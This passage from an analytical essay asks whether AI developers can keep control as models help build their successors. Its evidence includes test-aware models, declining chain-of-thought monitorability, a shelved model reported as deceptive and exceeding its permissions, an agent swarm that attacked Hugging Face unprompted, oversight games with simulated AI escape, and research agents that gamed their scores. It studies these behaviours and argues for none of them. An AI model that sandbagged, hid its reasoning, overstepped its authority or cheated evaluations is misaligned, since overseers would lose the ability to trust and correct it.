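This method scored 0.801, meaning that, given one case in which the fault increased and one in which it didn't, it would assign the first a higher probability about 80% of the time. It also did better than a forecaster that was given the results of training weaker models on the same data, so in these experiments reading the data was more useful than extrapolating from earlier models.

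On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad outcomes, the method was right 69.7% of the time. In the original test set, only about 22% of cases were bad. If the method is right 70% of the time for both kinds of case, out of 100 cases it would catch about 15 of the 22 bad ones and wrongly flag about 23 of the 78 good ones. That is accurate enough for choosing which datasets to examine more closely, but not for approving a successor.

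The forecasts also cover only a small part of how companies train models. Chen and colleagues used datasets of 1,000 examples and measured faults with multiple-choice questions. They did not test reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which Jose and Stastny's models learned to cheat. When they used their forecasts to remove suspicious examples, models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was too small to be sure of.

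### When a model recognises a test

A test is weaker evidence if the model can recognise it, because the model may behave differently when it thinks the situation is real. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real opportunities but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 95% of tests, it will misbehave in 0.5% of all tests. If its successor behaves just as badly in real use but recognises 99% of tests, the rate of misbehaviour in tests will fall to 0.1%. The successor will look five times safer, although only its ability to recognise tests has improved.

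In September 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported training OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding information from the people it works for. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. The researchers raised and lowered this awareness, and found that the more aware the model was, the less often it acted covertly. The training may well have improved o3, but probably by less than the drop in the tests suggests.

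Counting how often a model mentions being tested can miss cases where it recognizes a test but doesn't say so. In a passage quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than Opus 4.5 did, but further analysis suggested that Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) asks models whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. The leading models did much better than chance. On some of the benchmarks, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave an average probability of more than 83% that the transcript came from a test. They were judging finished transcripts, so they might do better or worse while carrying out a task themselves. A model that can recognise a test also won't necessarily change its behaviour because of it.

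### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Developers can partly make up for this by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before answering. This reasoning can reveal that a model suspects it is being tested or is planning to deceive someone. But GPT-6 Astra's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor its reasoning compared with earlier models.

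OpenAI found that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and was less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers pushed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing, and could sometimes carry out sabotage without being caught. OpenAI points out that these findings come mostly from experiments that told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra generally broke fewer safety and security rules than Sol. Both may be true, but good test results are weaker evidence if the model can hide what it is doing.

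Fortune (2026) describes a report that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design that lets a model do some of its reasoning internally instead of writing it out. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that the report had caused undue alarm and that the company had limited its use of the design. Gizmodo notes that Pachocki had helped write a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". That warning proved justified within little more than a year, but it was too general for anyone to predict from it which model would become harder to monitor or by how much.

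### The ratings of successive Claude models

Anthropic uses its experience with earlier models when it assesses new ones. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 cites this experience as one basis for what to expect from the model before looking at its test results. The report then covers tests of Opus 4.6 itself and whether the model could have undermined them. This is a sensible way to combine old and new evidence, but experience with earlier models is less useful when the training has changed a lot.

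Anthropic's later ratings changed only slightly. In May, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 was no more capable than its most capable model, Mythos Preview, and that the risk of catastrophe remained low. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the risk from misalignment as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In July, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a similar rating of "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 5*.

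"Very low" covers a range of risks, so the rating can stay the same while the risk goes up. Readers who looked only at the rating would have missed the increase that Anthropic reported.

As part of the case for Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already rated as very low risk. Similar abilities limit how much more harm Opus 5 could do than Fable 5, but they do not show that it is equally unlikely to try. To assess that, Anthropic had to test Opus 5 itself, and it found no new worrying signs.

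### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always report accurately what it had done, and went beyond what it had permission to do without checking first. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Free Press Journal) reports that it also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, did not name the two evaluations in the published account.

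OpenAI found the problems in testing before it released the model, and acted on them. But earlier results would have been misleading. At the beginning of September, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but that improvement did not continue in the next version.

The cause may have been an attempt to fix a different fault. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was better at avoiding "laziness", or stopping before it had finished a task. Jain said it was hard to get a model to push through obstacles while still respecting its limits. A model trained to keep going might learn to treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and OpenAI said it would investigate what went wrong.

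The source of the fault also matters for future models. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI intended to keep using the same base model for future generations of GPT-6, with reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. If the fault came from the later training, changing that training could prevent it in a new version. If it came from the base model, the new training might remove it or, as in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, only hide it from the usual tests.

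The case therefore shows both successful testing and failed prediction, though the evidence for the failure is indirect. OpenAI's planned launch suggests it expected the model to pass, but companies also plan launches they know they may have to cancel. Companies could make their forecasts easier to judge by recording, before training each model, how they expect its scores on each safety test to change.

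## Does building one version at a time give people control over the later ones?

Developers who cannot reliably predict how a new version will behave can still build it, examine it, and then decide whether to let it help build the next one. This requires much less than a proof or a forecast of what the tenth generation will value, because people only have to judge the current version. They can correct or withdraw it if they find something wrong.

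### The case for small steps

Evidence from earlier versions stays useful when each change is small. If a new version differs from the last in a few known ways, testers know where to look first, and they can keep the old version to compare it with or go back to. Developers also learn things from working systems that they could not learn by thinking about hypothetical ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. He compares studying the risks of those models to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks that developers can learn far more from current models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going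 seriously wrong.

His comparison also suggests that studying each version helps most when the next one is similar. If the models of 2023 were too simple to reveal much about those of 2026, today's models may be too simple to reveal much about those of 2029.

In 2010 Chalmers proposed a stricter form of the same idea, the "cautious intelligence explosion". It would go roughly like this:

1. Developers give the first AI and AI+ systems a strong aversion to creating further systems.
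2. People study these systems while the chain of successors is at a standstill.
3. If people like what they find, they create related systems that will go on to build more intelligent ones.
4. The new generation starts out with the same aversion, so the chain stops again until people have studied that generation too.

Chalmers also saw some reason to begin with systems that have no goals of their own and only answer questions or carry out set tasks. He did not expect this to last, because somebody would eventually build autonomous systems, if only by emulating a human brain.

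He warned that the cautious explosion is "very far from foolproof", though it might make a good outcome more likely. His other arguments help explain why. The aversion is itself a value, so an emergency could override it, as in his crisis case. Developers can train a system by rewarding it for declining to build successors, but they cannot be sure that it has come to dislike building them. Competition also gives them a reason to leave the aversion out. In practice, the leading companies are pursuing self-improvement rather than training systems to avoid it. Pachocki (2026) says in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, though he doubts that speeding up the field is the right choice for researchers collectively.

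### Two small models of repeated handover

Whether small steps are enough depends largely on what happens after a mistake. Two simple models with made-up numbers illustrate this. In both, a generation is "good" if it has the values its makers intended, and a good generation has a 95% chance of producing another good one.

In the first model, nobody repairs a mistake. The chance that the intended values survive ten handovers is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For twenty handovers it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

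In the second model, people manage to repair a bad generation half the time, so that the next one is good again. Let g be the share of good generations in the long run. Good generations come either from good ones or from repaired bad ones, so

g = 0.95g + 0.5(1 − g),

which gives g = 0.5/0.55, or about 91%. The share stays there however long the chain gets. People can therefore afford mistakes as long as they repair them much faster than they make them, and this is the best mathematical argument for building one version at a time.

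But the second model assumes that no bad generation can prevent its own repair, and that every attempt at repair has a fresh chance of success. The table shows the chance that a given generation is good when those assumptions change:

| Assumption about repair | After 10 handovers | After 20 handovers | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody repairs anything | 60% | 36% | 0% |
| Each attempt at repair works half the time | 91% | 91% | 91% |
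| The same, but one new fault in five blocks repair for good | 84% | 77% | 0% |
| Checks always catch one half of new faults and never catch the other half | 76% | 59% | 0% |

A bad generation might block repair by hiding its fault from testers or planting the same fault in its successor's training data. Even if only one fault in five has this effect, each handover from a good generation carries a 1% risk of permanently losing the intended values, and over enough handovers the loss becomes nearly certain.

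In the last row, no system resists repair, but the errors in checking are not independent, so a test that misses a fault once will miss it every time. For example, a developer who asked models trained partly on insecure code only the usual questions would keep missing their hidden fault.

Dependence between errors can also help. Suppose a training method has a 95% chance of preserving values at every handover, and otherwise fails at the first one. The chance of success is then 95% after twenty handovers, the same as after one. In that case, success depends almost entirely on getting the method right at the start and noticing early if it is wrong.

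### Would a system help people correct it?

In a 2017 essay on corrigibility, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a roughly correctable system will help people make it more correctable. If the system wants to do what its overseers would like, and they would like to find its faults, it has a reason to point them out. It has the same reason to build successors that people can correct. Christiano described this as a broad basin of attraction, similar to the resting places that Häggström took from Armstrong. A system that starts anywhere in the basin becomes easier to correct, so developers would only have to get the first system close to right.

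If Christiano is right, people can easily repair small faults, and only large ones prevent repair. The chance of lasting trouble then depends on how often a system builds a successor with a fault that large.

Yudkowsky thinks people should not rely on the basin. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, he argued that corrigibility conflicts with goal-directed reasoning, because a system will achieve little of what it wants if people switch it off. A system would therefore tend to become harder to correct as it got better at pursuing goals. His argument is strongest for a system whose main goals have nothing to do with its overseers. Christiano describes a system that cares about what its overseers want, so the two disagree partly over whether training can produce such a system and whether its concern for them would survive as it became more capable.

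The experiments described earlier do not settle this. Holtman's car-factory agent favours Yudkowsky's side, since a small change in one reward made it lobby over its button. The results from Askin and colleagues fit Christiano's side better, because good teachers repaired harmful students more fully than harmful teachers corrupted good ones. But the harmful students showed no sign of trying to resist correction.

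### What developers say about compounding faults

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes both possibilities. If models can one day build their own successors, they might be well enough aligned, and good enough at research, to solve alignment problems that people have not. They might also be wise enough to stop if they cannot solve them. Alternatively, the rare misalignment in today's models could compound from one generation to the next, "growing more frequent but less understood" until people lose control. Anthropic adds that people may be unable to build the tools needed to tell which is happening. That would match the bottom row of the table, where the checks miss the same faults every time.

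Pachocki is concerned that alignment may not improve fast enough to keep up with intelligence, while people's ability to monitor models declines. He does not predict that faults will compound. He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Amodei writes that self-improvement, left unchecked, could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems".

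These warnings carry some weight because they come from people who see unreleased models and have commercial reasons to sound reassuring. But they are judgements, and none of the three texts measures how a fault grows over several generations. The warnings describe different problems. Compounding means each generation is worse than the last. Outrunning could happen even if each generation were slightly better aligned than the last, as long as the harm a remaining fault could do grew faster than the faults shrank.

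### Why checking each version may not be enough

Pachocki emphasises that each new version is partly a new system. He describes large training runs as experiments that sometimes surprise the people running them and become harder to interpret as models become more capable. He also says the two main ways of training for alignment have weaknesses. In one, graders, usually AI models, reward behaviour that fits written principles. This works well on average but depends on how many kinds of situation the training covers. The other tries to give a model good habits of thought through the text it first learns from. Later training on very hard objectives can undermine those habits, because the model may learn to bend good-sounding reasoning to serve the objective.

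He gives an example of uneven learning from July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The agents obeyed a limit against manipulating people into helping them, but broke other limits they had learned in different settings. A tester who had checked only the first limit would have misjudged the agents.

Testing can also make faults harder to see if developers retrain the models that fail. Suppose that 10 out of 100 candidate models have a fault and a test catches 8 of them. If the developers discard those 8, 2 of the remaining 92 are faulty. But training a model is expensive, so they may instead retrain the 8 until they pass. If retraining fixes 4 of them and teaches the other 4 to pass despite the fault, 6 of the 100 models are faulty, down from 10, but the test can no longer detect any of them.

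Pachocki has this problem in mind when he explains why OpenAI tries not to train models on what their chains of thought look like. If training doesn't reward a model for writing innocent-looking reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to hide its aims there. He admits that the rule is getting harder to keep, because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI does have to supervise many of those messages.

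Mistakes in later versions may do more harm and leave less time to fix them. Amodei argues that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage even if its intentions were no worse than those of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet's hardware. A fault that people could safely study in one version might therefore be too dangerous to discover by trial in the next.

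Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is. He argues that the driver has to stop, not just slow down. Whether the comparison is fair depends on whether developers can detect faults in time. Slowing down keeps a driver safe if he can stop within the distance he can see, but if he can see nothing, it only delays his reaching the edge. The failures found in testing at OpenAI and elsewhere show that developers can detect some faults in time, but not how many they miss.

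#### The growing cost of a check

Faster building also makes it more tempting to shorten the checks, though they are no less necessary. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. The company has already seen this happen with Claude, which writes code faster than people can review it. Suppose that building a version takes eight weeks and checking it takes four. Skipping the check would make a company one and a half times as fast. If AI cuts the building time to one week and checking still takes four, skipping the check would make the company five times as fast.

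People may have more time than this suggests. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff, even though coding assistants are making the hard technical problems of scaling models easier to tackle. Slower progress would give people longer to study each version, but it would not help with faults they cannot detect.

#### Rivals

Chalmers expected competition to work against any constraint that slowed developers down, and the companies now say the same about themselves. Anthropic warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least careful developers catch up. A pause by one company would change who is in front without creating any wider agreement. Quartz (2026) reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who wrote the June essay with Marina Favaro, compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal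 and no brake.

Governments have so far done little to change this. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September call to slow down on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* described the call as an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), suggested that the laboratory with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. This rule would stop the laboratory from using its best model to build a successor, but a competitor could still use that model to build a better one. The frontier would then move, although Howard says that the rule would make it stand still by definition. Howard does not want to slow self-improvement himself. He was criticising Anthropic for warning about it while using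 its own best model for research.

### The decisions that people still make

People at the companies still decide whether to start a training run and whether to use the finished model internally, release it or withdraw it. The public hears mostly about release, but internal use affects successors more. A company can withhold a model from customers and still have it write code, produce training data and grade answers for the next one. For example, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra did not in itself prevent OpenAI from using it this way.

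Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) sets out principles for a law that would also cover the earlier decisions. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, frontier companies would have to assess a model's alignment, monitoring and security each time they began training it or using it internally. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. They could also stop a company from training or deploying a model above a certain level of ability unless its safety had improved to match, though Amodei does not propose specific levels.

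Withdrawing a model is less effective once it has helped to build others. Suppose version 5 writes training data for version 6 and grades answers for version 7, and the company then finds a serious fault in version 5. Going back to version 4 takes version 5 out of use, but its data and grades have already shaped versions 6 and 7. The company would have to know which parts of each successor came from version 5, and might have to retrain both. It can avoid this work only if it finds the fault before version 5 helps to build the others.

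A person's approval also means less if they cannot judge the alternatives. Anthropic says that people still choose the goals and decide which results to trust, and it has tested how long that advantage might last. It selected 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher was about to go off course. It then asked Claude models what they would do next, without showing them what happened afterwards. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026.

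These were moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so the comparison favours the models. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time. Human judgement therefore still adds a good deal. But if models become better at choosing experiments as well as running them, people may end up approving work that none of them has followed.

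#### Thresholds and safety cases

The companies' safety frameworks are meant to define when AI research by AI becomes dangerous. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels. A model is "High" if it helps researchers about as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer would have done in 2024. It is "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. Signs of this would be a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress taking a fifth as long as it did in 2024, for several months running. The framework calls for OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough.

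The second sign could appear too late to be much use. If each generation took four weeks, about three handovers would happen before the company had observed three months of such progress. Thresholds like Anthropic's line for "dramatic acceleration" also measure how much or how fast a model can contribute, not whether it passes on bad traits. A model could pass on a bad trait through a small part of the training data while still below the threshold, or might pass on none after crossing it.

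Pachocki would also require researchers to argue for safety before going further, building up safety cases step by step as models become more capable. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. Pachocki also wants rules such as OpenAI's framework to develop into safety standards that governments or outside auditors enforce.

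A safety case for a training run would be harder to write than one for a release, because the model does not exist yet. Developers would have to argue from earlier versions, from the new training data, and from limits on what the model can reach during training. Any weaknesses in that evidence would also weaken the safety case. But developers would have to write down which earlier results they were relying on and why they expected those results to hold for the new model, and outsiders could check afterwards whether they had been right.

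thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI can be built safely without making that argument. He also sees no explanation of how Anthropic would find out if it were wrong, although Amodei promises that the company would stop in that case.

### The pauses of late 2026

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September and released two GPT-6.2 models about seven weeks later, on 17 November. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Diario TI, he said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it might last longer. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 others to follow. It had found and corrected over 18,000 internal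 security problems.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, says that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, and that Google has not slowed down, releasing four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

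Anthropic's third measure comes closest to Chalmers' cautious explosion. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first and to let a qualified agency extend the period. Unlike Chalmers' version, the rule does not rely on the systems being reluctant to build successors, so it works whatever the model's goals are, provided that people keep to it.

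Häggström calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if six more generations remain before people can no longer stop the process, the waits add up to 84 days. Over the same six generations, the legal minimum would add 360 to 540 days, close to the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain.

Even those totals are probably too high, because Häggström assumes that progress stops during each wait, whereas researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make them 20% faster, 14 days of work with the old one achieves what would have taken 11.7 days with the new one, so each wait delays progress by only 2.3 days. Six such waits would delay it by about two weeks in total. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 10 to 15 days each, or two to three months in total.

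Even a wait that barely slows anyone down can be worthwhile, because it gives people time to examine a model before it influences the next one. But 14 days may not be enough to find the faults that matter. METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic took about eleven weeks. Although that was a different kind of investigation, it suggests that a careful outside assessment fits better into the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for the law than into the two weeks his company has adopted.

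In June, Anthropic wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Its own measures only partly meet this standard. The 14-day wait has a clear trigger and a fixed end, but the company decides which models advance the frontier. The training delay had no stated trigger, and it ends when Anthropic is satisfied with its progress. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents all these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

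Outsiders can now see a little of what happens inside AI companies. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access similar to an employee's since mid-October. thezvi welcomes this but says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators everything it promised, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. He expects companies that want to game the required risk reports to find a way.

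Critics disagree about who should make these decisions instead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that a regulator with the power to stop AI would be a single point of failure, and that Amodei does not say how to keep the regulator's aims in line. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Congressman Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, and has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders.

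Amodei thinks stopping AI development entirely is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on what other countries do, so thezvi asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If not, even a perfectly verified agreement would not persuade him to stop, and his case depends on the claim that developers can find and fix faults quickly enough while they keep building.

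## Can the current generation be relied on to align the next?

If AI systems speed up the building of new models, people may fall behind on finding and fixing faults unless AI systems speed up that work too. Some researchers therefore propose aligning one generation well enough to trust its help with aligning the next, which would then help align the one after. This way, people would never have to work out by themselves how to align a system far more intelligent than they are.

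### The case for handing over the research

Jan Leike, in his blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, set out this plan in March 2022, when he worked on alignment at OpenAI. He called the goal a minimal viable product for alignment, after the business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. It would be an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. He gave several reasons for thinking this easier than solving the whole problem:

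- A complete solution may be beyond what people can find, but they may still be able to build a system that finds one.
- The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try more things in parallel.
- It is often easier to judge an idea than to come up with it, so people could ask for a million ideas and keep the best.

The plan works only if people can recognise a good alignment proposal, perhaps with help from AI they already trust. Leike pointed out that if they can't, they would also fail to recognise the right proposal from a human. He admitted that the main drawback is that alignment research mostly consists of the same daily work as other machine-learning research, so a system that can do alignment research may speed up the rest of the field even more.

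In 2023 OpenAI adopted a version of the plan. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes a new team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The team aimed to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years by building a trustworthy AI researcher of roughly human ability. Leike said that he had no idea how to align a vastly smarter system, but that aligning the next generation was a much easier problem.

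The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, thinks that people have "a real shot" at doing so but could fail in many ways. He is most hopeful about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. AI systems could do a huge amount of it, including work on better oversight and on tools for seeing inside models. People could then use the results to safely automate conceptual research, such as deciding what would count as evidence that a system is safe. For this to work, he thinks people must find ways to evaluate the conceptual research, and the AI systems doing the research must not be scheming, or secretly pursuing their own aims.

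The plan also needs a first generation that is already fairly well aligned. In January 2026 Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem increasingly looked solvable, although early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning had cheated on tests and lied. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, also considers most current models pretty well aligned. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) agrees that alignment has improved as models have become more capable, but says it has not improved enough to match the higher stakes.

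### How a weaker supervisor might guide a stronger system

At each handover, people and the older system have to supervise a new one that may be more capable than they are. Researchers call methods for doing this scalable oversight. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's false claims. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) groups debate with prover-verifier games, in which one system argues for an answer and a weaker one checks the argument. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a recursive method in which models that have learned to predict human preferences help train more capable models.

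An early experiment was somewhat encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult questions with help from an unreliable language model. The assisted people did substantially better than the model alone or people without help.

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong model on a weaker model's answers, including its mistakes. The strong model often outperformed the weaker one, which they called weak-to-strong generalisation. This can happen because the strong model already has much of the ability the task requires, so the weaker model's answers mainly indicate which task to do.

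Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong student would be right 80% of the time if it trained on correct answers. If the student reaches 75% after training on the teacher's answers instead, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, a score of 0.75. A student that reproduced all of its teacher's mistakes would score 0.

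#### A chain of supervisors

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how far such supervision can stretch. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
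- In Backdoor Code, the Guard looks for a flaw that the Houdini has hidden in a program.
- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a company, the Guard monitors it, and another model decides what happens.

They rated the players by Elo, the system used in chess. A Guard rated d points below its Houdini wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), which is about 9% when d is 400. They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, taken from a public chatbot ranking.

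Which side gained more from greater capability depended on the game. In Debate and Wargames, more capable Guards won more often, but more capable Houdinis won only slightly more often, if at all. In Backdoor Code, the Houdinis gained more than the Guards. More of the flaws written by more capable Houdinis worked, though these Houdinis were no better at hiding them.

Engels and colleagues then calculated what would happen in a chain, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed. An example with made-up numbers shows why the length of the chain matters. Suppose the final system is 800 points ahead of the first supervisor in general ability, each point of general ability is worth a point in the game, and the game gives supervisors a 400-point head start:

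| Steps in the chain | Supervisor's net advantage at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 300 | 85% | 27% |

Using smaller steps makes each one easier, but it lengthens the chain and adds places to fail. The best choice here is about four steps, and oversight still fails two times out of three. If the game favours the system being overseen even when both systems are equally capable, a single step is best.

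Engels and colleagues estimated that, with a real gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of steps, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The success rates were lower for larger gaps. The Debate figure is close to chance, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time.

These percentages are not forecasts for real AI development. Nobody ran the chains, and the estimates come from lines fitted to single games in which researchers told the Houdinis to deceive. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, so it leaves out faults that every supervisor in the chain would miss. The practical lesson is that developers should keep the capability gap small at each handover and choose methods that give the supervisor an advantage.

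### Nine AI researchers on one problem

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that AI agents had done much better than two of its researchers on weak-to-strong training. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, who was by then at Anthropic, describe the experiment in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel for five days, for a total of 800 hours of work. Each copy started from a different broad research direction, planned and ran its own experiments, and shared code and findings with the others.

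The agents had to train a strong model, with about four billion parameters, to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, using only the judgements of a model about an eighth of that size as supervision. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. The agents recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

The result is striking, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The agents put in far more hours and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test. Trying the methods in other settings is a better check. The best one also worked on mathematics and programming, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, too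 small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied the method poorly, but nobody has shown that it works at that scale.

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem:

- In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often right, so they could ignore the weak teacher.
- In programming, they ran the code to see whether it worked, which also made the teacher unnecessary.
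- They tried many random starting points and kept whichever scored best.
- They changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. They fixed some of the weaknesses, and the agents found others. They had chosen the chatbot task for the main experiment because it was harder to cheat on.

### Ten faults and 28 human researchers

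Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents a task closer to aligning a successor, which was to reduce ten known faults, one at a time, in small open models. The faults included deception, flattery, power-seeking and giving in to users who try to get round a model's safety training. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on a single chip, and compared scores.

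The scoring made it hard to succeed by fixing only part of a problem. Each fault had three to five tests, and the score was the geometric mean of the improvements, which drops to zero if any test shows no improvement. If a method closed 40% of the gap to a perfect score on one test and 10% on another, it would score 20% (√(0.4 × 0.1)), compared with 25% under an ordinary average. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents could not train on test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

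For every fault, the best-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents did not know about. The methods chosen for further study worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they usually helped in longer conversations where an automated auditor called Petri tries to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents worked with only one test, the improvement did not carry over, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

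Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety research also proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people had at most eight hours each and could not test or revise their ideas, while each of the agents' results was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference to their results.

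A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted essentially the same model to try for a higher score by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery". In others, agents imitated the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from cheating. The count includes only the cheating that the monitor detected, though, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

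#### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

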